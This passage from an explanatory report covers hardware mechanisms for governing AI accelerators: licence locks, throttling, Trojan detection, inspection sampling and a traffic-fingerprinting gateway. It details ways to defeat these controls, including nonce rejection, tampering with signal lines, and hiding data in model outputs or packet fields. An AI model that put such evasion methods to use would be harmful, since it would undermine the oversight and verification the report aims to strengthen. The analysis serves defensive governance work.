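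In April 2024, Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and deploy it within a year in the best case. This was a rough estimate, made without access to the chips' internal designs. No manufacturer is known to have deployed such firmware for governing AI, and Nvidia opposes the idea.

### A dedicated block

A designer who can change the die could add a block dedicated to governance. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware is current and, where the rules require it, that the chip has a valid licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating.

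Similar security processors are already widely used in chips for other purposes. Petrie and Aarne mention Intel's Management Engine, a processor on many Intel chips that supports theft prevention and the licensing of extra functions. CNAS gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a reliable mechanism that also protects customers' privacy. Both products show that manufacturers can put a security processor on a complex die and sell it in large numbers, but neither has to resist a state that owns thousands of the devices and wants to defeat their security.

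A dedicated block would be easier to examine than a controller that also manages the rest of the GPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the block's design while the rest of the accelerator stays proprietary. According to Ansari, the flexHEG reports recommend starting from open-source security processors such as OpenTitan or Caliptra.

The size of the block depends on what it does. A lock that only checks licences could be tiny. The governance chip that Petrie and Aarne would like, with 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, might take up about as much space as one of the GPU's processing units.

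A single governance block is vulnerable because it has to signal its decision to the rest of the accelerator. An attacker who could force that signal to mean "allowed" would not need to break any cryptography. The attack would be delicate on a modern die, but the attacker would need to tamper with only one signal.

### Thousands of embedded locks

Petrie's 2025 proposal removes that single target by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block would check licences independently and control a small piece of logic that the accelerator needs, such as an adder, or a switch that sends a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the switch stops, data no longer reaches the right place and the accelerator's results are wrong.

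One block would work as follows:

1. When the power comes on, its usage allowance is zero and its switch does nothing. The block uses electrical noise to generate a nonce, and a controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner.
2. The owner sends the nonces to the authority that approves use of the accelerator. The authority signs a licence for each nonce and returns it.
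3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, and checks that the licence contains its own current nonce. If both are correct, it increases its allowance by a specified amount.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the switch stops until another valid licence arrives.

A licence for 10¹⁴ operations would last about 14 hours if the switch performed two billion a second. Two licences a day would keep the accelerator running with a few hours in reserve.

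This design would also protect accelerators between fabrication and provisioning, so those on a wafer stolen straight from the factory would already be locked. The blocks need no keys or settings from a later factory step.

#### The area and the nonces

The circuit that checks signatures makes up almost all of a security block. Petrie cites a compact design for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, with about 9,000 gates. A gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation, and Petrie counts four transistors for each. This gives about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 to include the rest of the block.

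Ten thousand blocks would therefore contain 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would add about 0.5%. They would add the same share of area only if engineers can pack them as densely as the rest of the chip. The estimate also leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences across the die. Petrie expects the area to matter less than the extra work of fitting thousands of blocks into the layout without slowing the signals around them.

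The estimate that a new nonce has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one contains an arithmetical slip. Petrie assumes a million accelerators with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block each day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

The paper gives the figure as 36 × 10¹². A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so the correct chance is about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶. The printed figure would match 10,000 blocks per accelerator, the number Petrie uses for the area.

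The slip makes no practical difference. Even an attacker who could draw a billion new nonces a second for a year would have about a 1 in 3 billion chance of a match, which would unlock only one block for one licence. Tampering with the source of randomness is a more realistic danger. Petrie proposes combining several sources in each block, so that an attacker who controlled one could not predict the nonce.

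The nonces create a problem for secure data centres because someone could hide stolen information among them. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 nonces come to 160 kilobytes per accelerator, and a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have to send out about 5 gigabytes of this random-looking data a day. Petrie acknowledges the concern but puts the output at only about 10 kilobytes per accelerator, which corresponds to several hundred blocks. Adding blocks makes the accelerator harder to unlock, but it also makes the outgoing data harder to police.

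#### How much the repetition helps

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 accelerators. It could spend at most $100,000 on each accelerator, or $10 on each block if an accelerator has 10,000 blocks.

The attacker also needs to be very reliable. Suppose a method defeats a block without damaging the nearby logic 99.9% of the time, and a single block left locked is enough to spoil the accelerator's results. The chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99%, the chance would rise to 37%, so the protection depends on the risk that each attempt damages the chip. Petrie would increase that risk by placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control. The smallest features of a modern accelerator are also too fine for most common circuit-editing machines to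 resolve.

These calculations assume that each block fails independently. A mistake in the shared design would appear in all 10,000 blocks, and an attacker who found it might unlock the accelerator as easily as if it had only one. An attacker might also not need to defeat every block. If each block controlled a single processing unit, defeating half of them could unlock half the accelerator's computing power. Petrie therefore wants auditors to confirm that every path for data and computation passes through several blocks.

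Using different kinds of block would reduce the risk that they all share the same flaw. Some could use signatures that resist attack by quantum computers. Others could each share a secret key with the authority, but the factory would then have to install those keys, which would bring back the gap before provisioning.

Petrie also sketches a block that needs no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits, and the authority would have a copy. Each nonce would select 50 positions, and a valid licence would contain the bits at those positions. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. That would take about 2²⁵ (34 million) guesses, or a year at one guess a second.

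The estimate of a year is too optimistic if the attacker can reject nonces. About one nonce in 6,500 would leave 12 or fewer unknown bits, which would take at most 4,096 guesses. At one nonce or guess a second, the attacker could wait for such a nonce and finish in about three hours. Forcing a new nonce after every wrong guess would raise the average time to about six weeks. The block would also need a larger secret or a strict limit on requests.

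Petrie does not report a test chip for this design, and no later prototype is publicly known. In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as requiring research and development. Ansari also sees a weakness in the design, because the blocks are spread across the whole chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A dedicated processor in an enclosure would be easier to protect physically.

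#### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research institute, in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal speed. At that rate, 2,048 accelerators would need about 15 years to repeat DeepSeek's 56-day training run.

Engineers at Princeton have studied circuits that could slow the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system, including the L2 cache, a store of data that all the processing units share. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of a user's prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of the answer by 80% but hardly affected the processing of the prompt. A useful control would therefore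 need to combine several restrictions.

The circuits would add little hardware, fewer than about 10,000 one-bit memory cells, and the new speed would settle within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second. But these results come from a simulator, and the workloads represent the use of finished models rather than training. Ma and Forzani also assume that no attacker can alter the hardware on the chip. The circuits could replace the halt in a governance design, but they would need the same protection against tampering.

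### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrating the hardware into all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older accelerators would then lose their value for the most advanced AI development over another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The total delay would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers start work.

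| Proposal | Until the first governed accelerators | Until older accelerators are displaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing firmware (Petrie, 2024) | 12 months in the best case | No wait where owners install the update | 12 months in the best case |
| Integrated hardware (Petrie and Aarne) | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Security module (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years | About 4 years, as Ansari cites it | 5.5 to 8 years |

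The two hardware estimates largely agree, but they are not independent because Onni Aarne contributed to both. The first part, design, is especially uncertain because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, and Petrie and Aarne rely on reports that a major change takes about three years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, governed accelerators would replace ungoverned ones between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. The target in the flexHEG reports was large-scale deployment by 2027, which integrated hardware can no longer meet.

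The second part depends on continued growth. Petrie cites Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, today's accelerators would supply about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9, even if none of them broke down. If growth slowed, today's accelerators would remain important for longer.

Accelerators also keep working after newer ones replace them. The H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 could repeat the run in 2035 if their owner maintained them. The estimate therefore covers only when integrated governance could reach the leading projects. An agreement meant to prevent smaller runs as well would have to account for the older accelerators separately.

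Governments may still have reason to act now, even if the delay is long. CNAS points out that they could require the security features now and leave them unused until a need arises. Petrie suggests using the same licence format for firmware and hardware, so that regulators could begin with the weaker firmware version and keep their procedures when the stronger hardware version arrives.

### Outside inspection and the manufacturer's cooperation

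Outsiders cannot easily examine a governance function inside a proprietary chip. Foreign inspectors may suspect that it contains a hidden way to spy on the owner or to let the manufacturer's own government escape the rules. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose the dedicated block with a published design, and imaging of sampled chips to check that they match it.

Publication helps less with the connections around the block. Even a perfect block is useless if the accelerator can keep running after the block signals it to stop, and the circuits that respond to that signal are in the proprietary part of the chip. Inspectors would have to see at least those circuits. Petrie's embedded blocks make this problem much larger, because there are thousands of connections and inspectors would need most of the layout to confirm that no path bypasses the blocks. This arrangement is therefore the hardest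 for a rival state to verify, as well as the hardest for an attacker to remove.

Integration also gives the accelerator's designer a veto, because only Nvidia can change an Nvidia die or sign the firmware that runs on it. The same company therefore designs the restrictions, and it loses sales if they inconvenience customers. Petrie proposes that independent researchers test the mechanism, and that regulators rather than manufacturers decide who receives a licence.

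Governments could reward manufacturers that build in the governance function. CNAS recommends advance commitments on export markets, under which the US government would promise looser export rules for chips with specified security features. This might persuade an American company that wants to sell abroad, but it would not influence a Chinese company that designs accelerators for the Chinese market. An international agreement would therefore need the Chinese government to impose a similar requirement.

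### Flaws that no update can correct

Engineers can replace faulty firmware on an accelerator in a customer's data centre, but they cannot change its circuits. If an attacker finds a flaw in a security block, every accelerator made from the same masks may remain vulnerable for the rest of its life. Similarly, if a public key is built into the circuit and someone steals the matching private key, the authority cannot revoke the key on existing accelerators.

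A flaw could also lock accelerators that their owners are entitled to use. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they already use for a chip's other blocks, which also have to work the first time. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but a governance block, unlike an ordinary one, also has to withstand people who spend years looking for an input that makes it fail.

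Designers could permanently build only the default lock and the signature check into the circuit, and put the more complicated rules in signed firmware that can be updated. CNAS proposes that the security module block outdated firmware from running, so that owners have to install corrections. However, anyone who can sign an update can also weaken the rules. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each update, which limits that power but could delay an urgent correction.

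### The fear of a remote kill switch

The most politically powerful objection is that someone else could turn off the owner's accelerators. Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* sets out Nvidia's position that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argues that a built-in control would help hackers and hostile governments, because they could exploit a single vulnerability to disable every chip that contained it. Nvidia's GPUs are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management, where a sudden shutdown could endanger people.

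Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption, but the government kept access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users trusted it less because the government had access. Reber also rejects the comparison between a hardware kill switch and remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls the wipe, whereas a kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

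Some of this criticism does not apply to the licensing proposals. CNAS says that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, and would apply mainly to the data-centre chips that export controls already cover. That would exempt most scanners and games consoles. Petrie's off-switch has a published design, and the buyer would know about it. The accelerator stops when its allowance runs out, not when it receives a shutdown signal, so a hacker could not halt it early with a false message without also finding a flaw in the blocks.

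Reber's point about concentrated power is harder to answer. An authority can disable a data centre by refusing to issue licences as surely as by sending a shutdown signal, though it takes a few hours or days longer. Backup keys and longer licences would help against breakdowns and sabotage, but not if the owner's government were in a dispute with the authority.

Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement political rather than technical. Many states would refuse to depend on a foreign government's permission to use their own computers. One reply is to require several governments to approve a licence, or to require several to agree before anyone can withhold one. If all five governments in a group must sign, any one of them can shut the accelerators down. If one signature is enough, no single government can shut them down, but any one can keep a violator's accelerators running.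 A majority rule lies between these, and Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Even milder controls draw suspicion. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia developed optional software that estimates where a GPU is, and that China's cybersecurity regulator asked the company whether such features could give the United States a backdoor. Nvidia denies that they could.

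The company has since accepted more tracking. In November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the identity and location of their chips with its Fleet Intelligence software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make manufacturers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The company's announcement did not include a way to disable a diverted chip, and the bill would not require one.

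Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, wants to go further. He plans to propose in 2027 that advanced processors need an operating licence and verify it before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster also says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the location requirement, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Even by his account, they were talking about locating chips, which existing hardware can support, not about the on-die locks that would stop a diverted chip from working.

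## Tampering during fabrication and how it can be detected

Building the governance function into the accelerator's die prevents early diversion, but it also means that one designer and one factory control both the function and the accelerator. Either could alter the function so that it looks complete but no longer restricts the accelerator. A separate governance chip is exposed to similar tampering in its own factory. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes hardware Trojans as a greater risk in the early stages of design and manufacturing than once a chip is in use.

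### Changes that would defeat the governance function

A Trojan could make the governance chip always return "allowed", make its nonces predictable so that old licences work again, or leak its private key. Ordinary testing might reveal a Trojan that is always active. For example, a tester could withhold the licence and check that the accelerator stops. An attacker would therefore prefer a Trojan that does nothing until it receives a particular input. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes these as the most challenging kind, because they stay dormant in normal operation.

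Suppose the trigger is a secret 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, so testers who tried a billion random numbers a second for a year would have roughly a 1 in 600 chance of finding it.

Someone may tamper with the design before the factory receives it. Chip designers license many of their circuit blocks from other companies and use outside software to turn a design into a layout. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) describes the design stage as particularly vulnerable for these reasons. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is little transparency about the security of licensed blocks. A malicious block is hard for inspectors to detect because it is part of the official design, so the finished chip will match that design.

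A factory could also tamper with a chip without adding anything to the circuit, by changing the dopants. These are small amounts of other elements added to the silicon, and they determine how each transistor behaves. The wrong dopants can leave a transistor permanently on or off even though every gate and wire is in place. TTI Europe (2016), a distributor of electronic components, warns that finding such a change often means taking the whole chip apart layer by layer under an electron microscope.

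The packaging company could swap a genuine die for an altered one. If it did so before provisioning, the altered die would receive a genuine certificate and pass every later identity check. Generating each die's key at the wafer test and recording the public half would expose the swap, because the altered die would have a different key.

| Change | Who could make it | Would the chip match its approved design? | Most promising check |
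|---|---|---|---|
| Added or replaced circuit | Factory or mask maker | No | Imaging, compared with the layout |
| Malicious licensed block | Supplier to the designer | Yes | Analysis of the block before fabrication |
| Dopant change | Factory | Its gates and wires would | Very detailed imaging, or tests of the affected function |
| Exchanged die | Packaging company | No | A key recorded at the wafer test, or imaging |

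### Checking the design and the layout

Engineers first describe a chip in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software translates the description into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, which gives the exact shapes for the masks. Someone could insert a Trojan at any of these steps, so approving the original description is not enough.

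*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the comparison into two parts. Inspectors would check that the finished chip matches the claimed layout, and that the layout corresponds to the claimed netlist. For the second part, they could work backwards from the layout to recover the circuit, as companies already do in patent disputes. They could instead rerun the design software and compare the results, but two runs may produce different layouts from the same description. Rerunning the software would also be expensive, because designing one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

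Inspectors then have to decide whether the chip's circuit does the same thing as the approved one. Suppose the approved circuit lets the accelerator run only if the licence is valid *and* the firmware is current. Only one of the four combinations of those conditions should let it run, but if someone replaced the AND gate with an OR gate, three would. Testing four combinations is easy, but a real governance chip has too many to test individually. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover them all at once. Baker and colleagues note that it takes a lot of labour and is hard to apply to complex hardware, which favours a small governance block with a narrow job.

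Formal methods can also help with licensed blocks. *Analyzing Threats and Detecting Trojans Through Formal Analysis in a Semiconductor 3PIP* combines them with threat modelling, in which engineers list what an attacker might try and check the block for each possibility. A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. If nobody specified that the block must never send out the private key, a proof that it handles licences correctly would not reveal a leak of the key.

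Publishing the design would let rival states do this work separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports little precedent for a fast processor that distrustful parties all accept, and cites the open-source project OpenTitan as an example of what exists. An open design can also contain a deliberate weakness that looks like an innocent choice. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards in this way (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, 2025). They suggest that designers from different states work together and justify each choice to one another. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors must confirm that the open block is connected to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

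### Imaging dismantled chips

A flawless design doesn't guarantee that the factory built the chip as designed. Inspectors can check by dismantling some of the chips and comparing them with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this method on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations and provides the best controlled evidence of how well it works.

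A red team of researchers created ten differences between each chip and its design file, at random positions. Six were replaced logic cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. The other four were extra logic cells where the design had only filler, which does nothing. Across all the chips, 40 of about 3.4 million cells were different. A blue team then removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the design.

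| Manufacturing generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the images were less clear. The team found three of the six replaced cells on that chip, but so small a sample is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. There were also 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust and debris, and someone would have to examine each alarm. Co-author Steffen Becker told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a few dozen were quick to sort out by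 hand.

Better equipment should improve these results. Becker suggested a more advanced microscope, which would cost millions of dollars, or better image processing. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* also mentions working in a clean room to keep dust off the samples.

The inspectors had other advantages in the experiment. They had a design file they could trust, and they looked for changed cells, which appear in the lowest layer. The experiment did not test dopant changes, and the inspectors might not have seen a change confined to the wiring above.

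### From 28 nm to current accelerators

Petrie describes AI accelerators as made with processes below about 7 nm, several generations beyond the most advanced chip in the study, which was 28 nm. No comparable detection study of such an accelerator is publicly known, but the numbers from the 28 nm chip can still give a sense of the scale.

Inspecting that chip produced 360 false alarms among 1.47 million cells, or about 1 in 4,100. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which is about 20 billion cells at four transistors each. At the same rate, inspectors would get almost 5 million false alarms from one H100. A lock with 9,000 gates, the size of the signature circuit in Petrie's off-switch, would produce about two false alarms.

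The time required also depends on how much of the die the inspectors examine. The blue team photographed slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. At that speed, an 800-square-millimetre die, which is roughly the size of a leading accelerator's, would take about three and a half years. A governance block of four square millimetres would take about 150 hours.

These figures are probably too low, because smaller features need finer images. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels, and 150 hours would become 600. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for one small 130 nm chip that range from less than a minute to almost 31 days, depending on the settings.

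Using more microscopes would shorten the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest dismantling several copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and photographing them all at once. Chips can have up to 100 layers, so this would destroy many accelerators. They also suggest examining only certain components, such as the security module.

A separate governance chip would make imaging much easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that such a chip needs far less performance than the accelerator, so a factory could make it with older technology, perhaps at 65 nm, where the blue team found every change. The chip would then be too slow for some of the monitoring that Petrie and Aarne have in mind, and the lock on the accelerator's own die would still have to use the latest technology. But the lock could be small enough for inspectors to examine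 closely.

### Tests that leave the chip intact

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) presents a way to do this without damaging the chip. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors, but they can rule out large areas of extra circuitry. Huang proposes combining them with the chip's self-tests, because a Trojan that can fake a complicated self-test needs extra circuitry, which the camera may reveal.

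According to slides published by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the method requires the back of the chip's silicon to be exposed and suits the lightly doped silicon that TSMC uses. Some other manufacturers' silicon scatters too much of the light. An inspector would also have to remove an accelerator's cooling equipment. The method would be better at detecting a swapped die or a large added block than a few replaced cells.

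Other tests look for side effects of an altered circuit, such as a change in power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or the time a signal takes to arrive. Even a dormant Trojan may have a slight effect, but it has to stand out from the normal variation between untampered chips. Ten thousand extra transistors in an H100 would add one for every 8 million already there, which nobody would notice in the power consumption of the whole accelerator. In one of Petrie's security blocks, which has 40,000 transistors, they would increase the transistor count by 25%. The governance block should therefore allow testers to measure it separately.

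Many of these tests also need a known good chip to compare against. Inspectors could create a reference by measuring some chips before dismantling and imaging them. If the images match the design, the earlier measurements show how a good chip behaves, and inspectors can compare the remaining chips with them. But if the microscope missed a Trojan, the reference would include its effects. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* proposes a way to use electromagnetic measurements without a known good chip, which would avoid this problem.

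### How many chips to dismantle

Dismantling destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose 1% of a shipment is altered. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being genuine, and two chips have a 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, chance of both being genuine. In general, if a fraction f is altered and inspectors examine n chips, the chance that they miss every altered one is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

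If a fraction f of the chips has been tampered with, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains none of them is about (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 5%. That takes 299 chips if f is 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, and 2,995 if f is 0.1%. When f is small, the required sample is about 3/f chips.

The formula assumes a random sample and a test that detects every altered chip. If the test detects an altered chip only half the time, inspectors need to sample about twice as many chips.

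| Share of chips altered | Sample needed with a perfect test | Sample needed if the test detects half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An adversary who wants to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run needs about 2,048 altered accelerators. If the factory makes a million accelerators, about 0.2% of them would be altered, and inspectors would have to dismantle about 1,460 for a 95% chance of finding one. At 150 hours of microscope time each, that would take 25 microscopes running continuously for a year. If the factory makes ten million, the sample rises to about 14,600.

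Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000. They calculate that this would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, though their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance that none is sampled. For 2,048 altered devices, the chance would be 87%. But they would allow inspectors to limit the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, to some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged a tenth of the sample, and only imaging could reveal the change, the 87% chance would fall to about 19%.

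A change to the masks is in every chip, so f is 100% and testing one chip is enough if the test can detect the change. If it cannot, dismantling 3,000 chips will hardly help, because more copies can average out dust and noise in the images but cannot reveal something the microscope is unable to show. Inspectors also need a trusted layout to compare the chips with, since the chips are all altered in the same way and comparing them with one another would not reveal the change.

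Spending months on a few chips is a better way to detect a mask change than spending a few days on each of a thousand. Inspectors still need to do both, because a factory could use a second set of masks for part of its production. Neither approach helps with chips that the factory never presents for inspection.

### When the inspected states make the chips

Baker and colleagues observe that hardware security research often distrusts the factory but trusts the designer. Under an international agreement, however, designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all be working for the same government. Aarne and Petrie expect the participating states to be the main attackers.

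A state that helps make the governance chips would also know how the inspections work and might be able to influence them. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post, explains why buyers cannot convince others that their chips are free of Trojans by dismantling some of them: the buyer and the manufacturer may be colluding. The same problem applies to governance chips, so each rival bloc would need to help choose and examine the chips to be dismantled.

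Keeping production at home would not remove the risk either. An expert quoted by Semiconductor Engineering points out that a domestic factory can also have spies among its staff.

Aarne and Petrie propose close supervision of the factory that makes the governance chips. Each major bloc would have a representative on site, alongside cameras and background checks. Some machines might require an international representative's authorisation before they could produce a different design. A separate organisation would test the finished chips, and nobody would know in advance which test centre a particular chip would go to. The supervisors would also invite intelligence agencies to try to defeat these arrangements and would reward them for succeeding.

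Customers would receive randomly chosen devices, which would make it much harder for a state to obtain the altered ones. Suppose a state buys a fifth of all production. To end up with 2,048 altered accelerators, it would have to alter about 10,240, and the other 8,000 or so would go to other buyers. With one device in 1,000 sampled, the chance that the sample includes an altered device would rise from 87% with 2,048 altered devices to more than 99.99% with 10,240.

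Random distribution does not help against a mask change, because every buyer receives altered accelerators. Only the state that made the change would know the trigger, and it could exempt its own accelerators while its rivals' remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version of their measures would probably make production harder to attack than other parts of the system. That seems plausible for changes to selected batches. For a mask change, it depends on whether inspectors can find a small alteration in the latest generation of chips, and the alterations missed at 28 nm are a reason for caution.

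*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available checks from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral organisations could carry out the verification, using methods that let manufacturers share evidence without revealing commercial secrets.

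A governance chip would presumably belong in the strictest category. For Trojans that inspectors discover only after delivery, Baker and colleagues suggest refusing to use the affected hardware or relying on another verification method. Designers could also build the system to remain trustworthy even if one of its chips is altered.

### Governance chips that check one another

Petrie and Aarne's proposal for a device with several governance chips, which follows the majority of them, can be adapted for rival states. Aarne and Petrie describe a version with two chips that meet the same specification, each designed and manufactured by a different bloc. The device would lock if the chips' outputs ever differed. A Trojan in one chip could not get a forbidden computation approved, because the other chip would not approve it. Other countries could also trust the arrangement as long as they believed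 the two blocs would not collude.

With only two chips per accelerator, however, either bloc could lock its rival's accelerators by making its own chip's output differ from the other's. Breakdowns would also be more common, because a failure in either chip would stop the accelerator. If 1% of governance chips failed each year, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have about 47 such failures in 54 days.

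With three chips and a majority vote, no single chip could approve or block a computation, and the accelerator would keep running if one chip broke. If technicians replaced broken chips within a week, a second chip in the same group would fail before the repair only about once every five years across the whole cluster. The difficulty would be finding a third manufacturer that neither of the other two could control.

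All these arrangements need a circuit to compare the outputs. Adding governance chips doesn't help if an attacker can alter this circuit. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with a secure enclosure that both blocs trust, possibly made of several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Putting the circuit on the accelerator's die would make it harder to reach but would again require trusting the accelerator's factory.

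The chips would also need to receive the same data and the same random numbers, if they use any, because otherwise two untampered chips would produce different outputs. Aarne and Petrie leave the engineering details open. They expect the extra hardware to be affordable and say, for example, that an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost would not be fatal to the proposal.

The chips need not be equally fast. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores a system in which a fast, untrusted chip produces a mathematical proof that its results are correct, and a slower, trusted chip checks the proof. A state could make the slower chip in an old factory of its own. The proof could show that a governance calculation was correct, but not that the accelerator had done no other work in the meantime.

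### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the problem of Trojans in the governance chip by not having a processor that both sides must trust. They propose a gateway between a data centre and the outside world that would fingerprint all data passing through and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the operator kept the data. The inspectors could later choose some of the fingerprints and require the operator to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, where a separate system would rerun the work and check that it matched what the operator had declared.

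Each side would rely on its own components and watch the other's. A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fibre between two paths and has no processor in which someone could hide a Trojan. One splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator could recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the inspectors were receiving nothing else. A second splitter would let the inspectors' equipment check that the operator had not altered the fingerprints on the way.

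The operator might try to hide messages in the technical fields attached to each packet of data, some of which normally contain random numbers. The gateway would overwrite those fields with numbers that the operator and the inspectors had generated together. For example, suppose the inspectors choose 1011 and the operator chooses 0110. Each commits to its choice before either reveals it. They then compare the numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. As long as one side chose randomly, the other cannot control the result. Rival states could use the same method to decide which chips to dismantle.

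The gateway would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator could not signal through their timing.

The sampling formula also applies to the fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records. Checking a record does not destroy an accelerator, so large samples are much more practical here than in a chip factory.

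The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's answers. An operator could hide information in small variations that a rerun cannot distinguish from normal rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token, the unit of text that a model produces. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the whole cluster is busy and the operator controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would narrow the gap.

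The gateway is still a proposal. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical data-centre link, although other researchers have built similar traffic filters that reach that speed. Cankaya's team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Even a perfect gateway would help verify compliance, not enforce it. It would make it harder to smuggle out the results of a forbidden computation, provided inspectors could rule out hidden cables and radio links. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for undeclared accelerators to other methods. Accelerators diverted to a secret data centre would never send traffic through the gateway.

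## Seals and enclosures that protect hardware in transit

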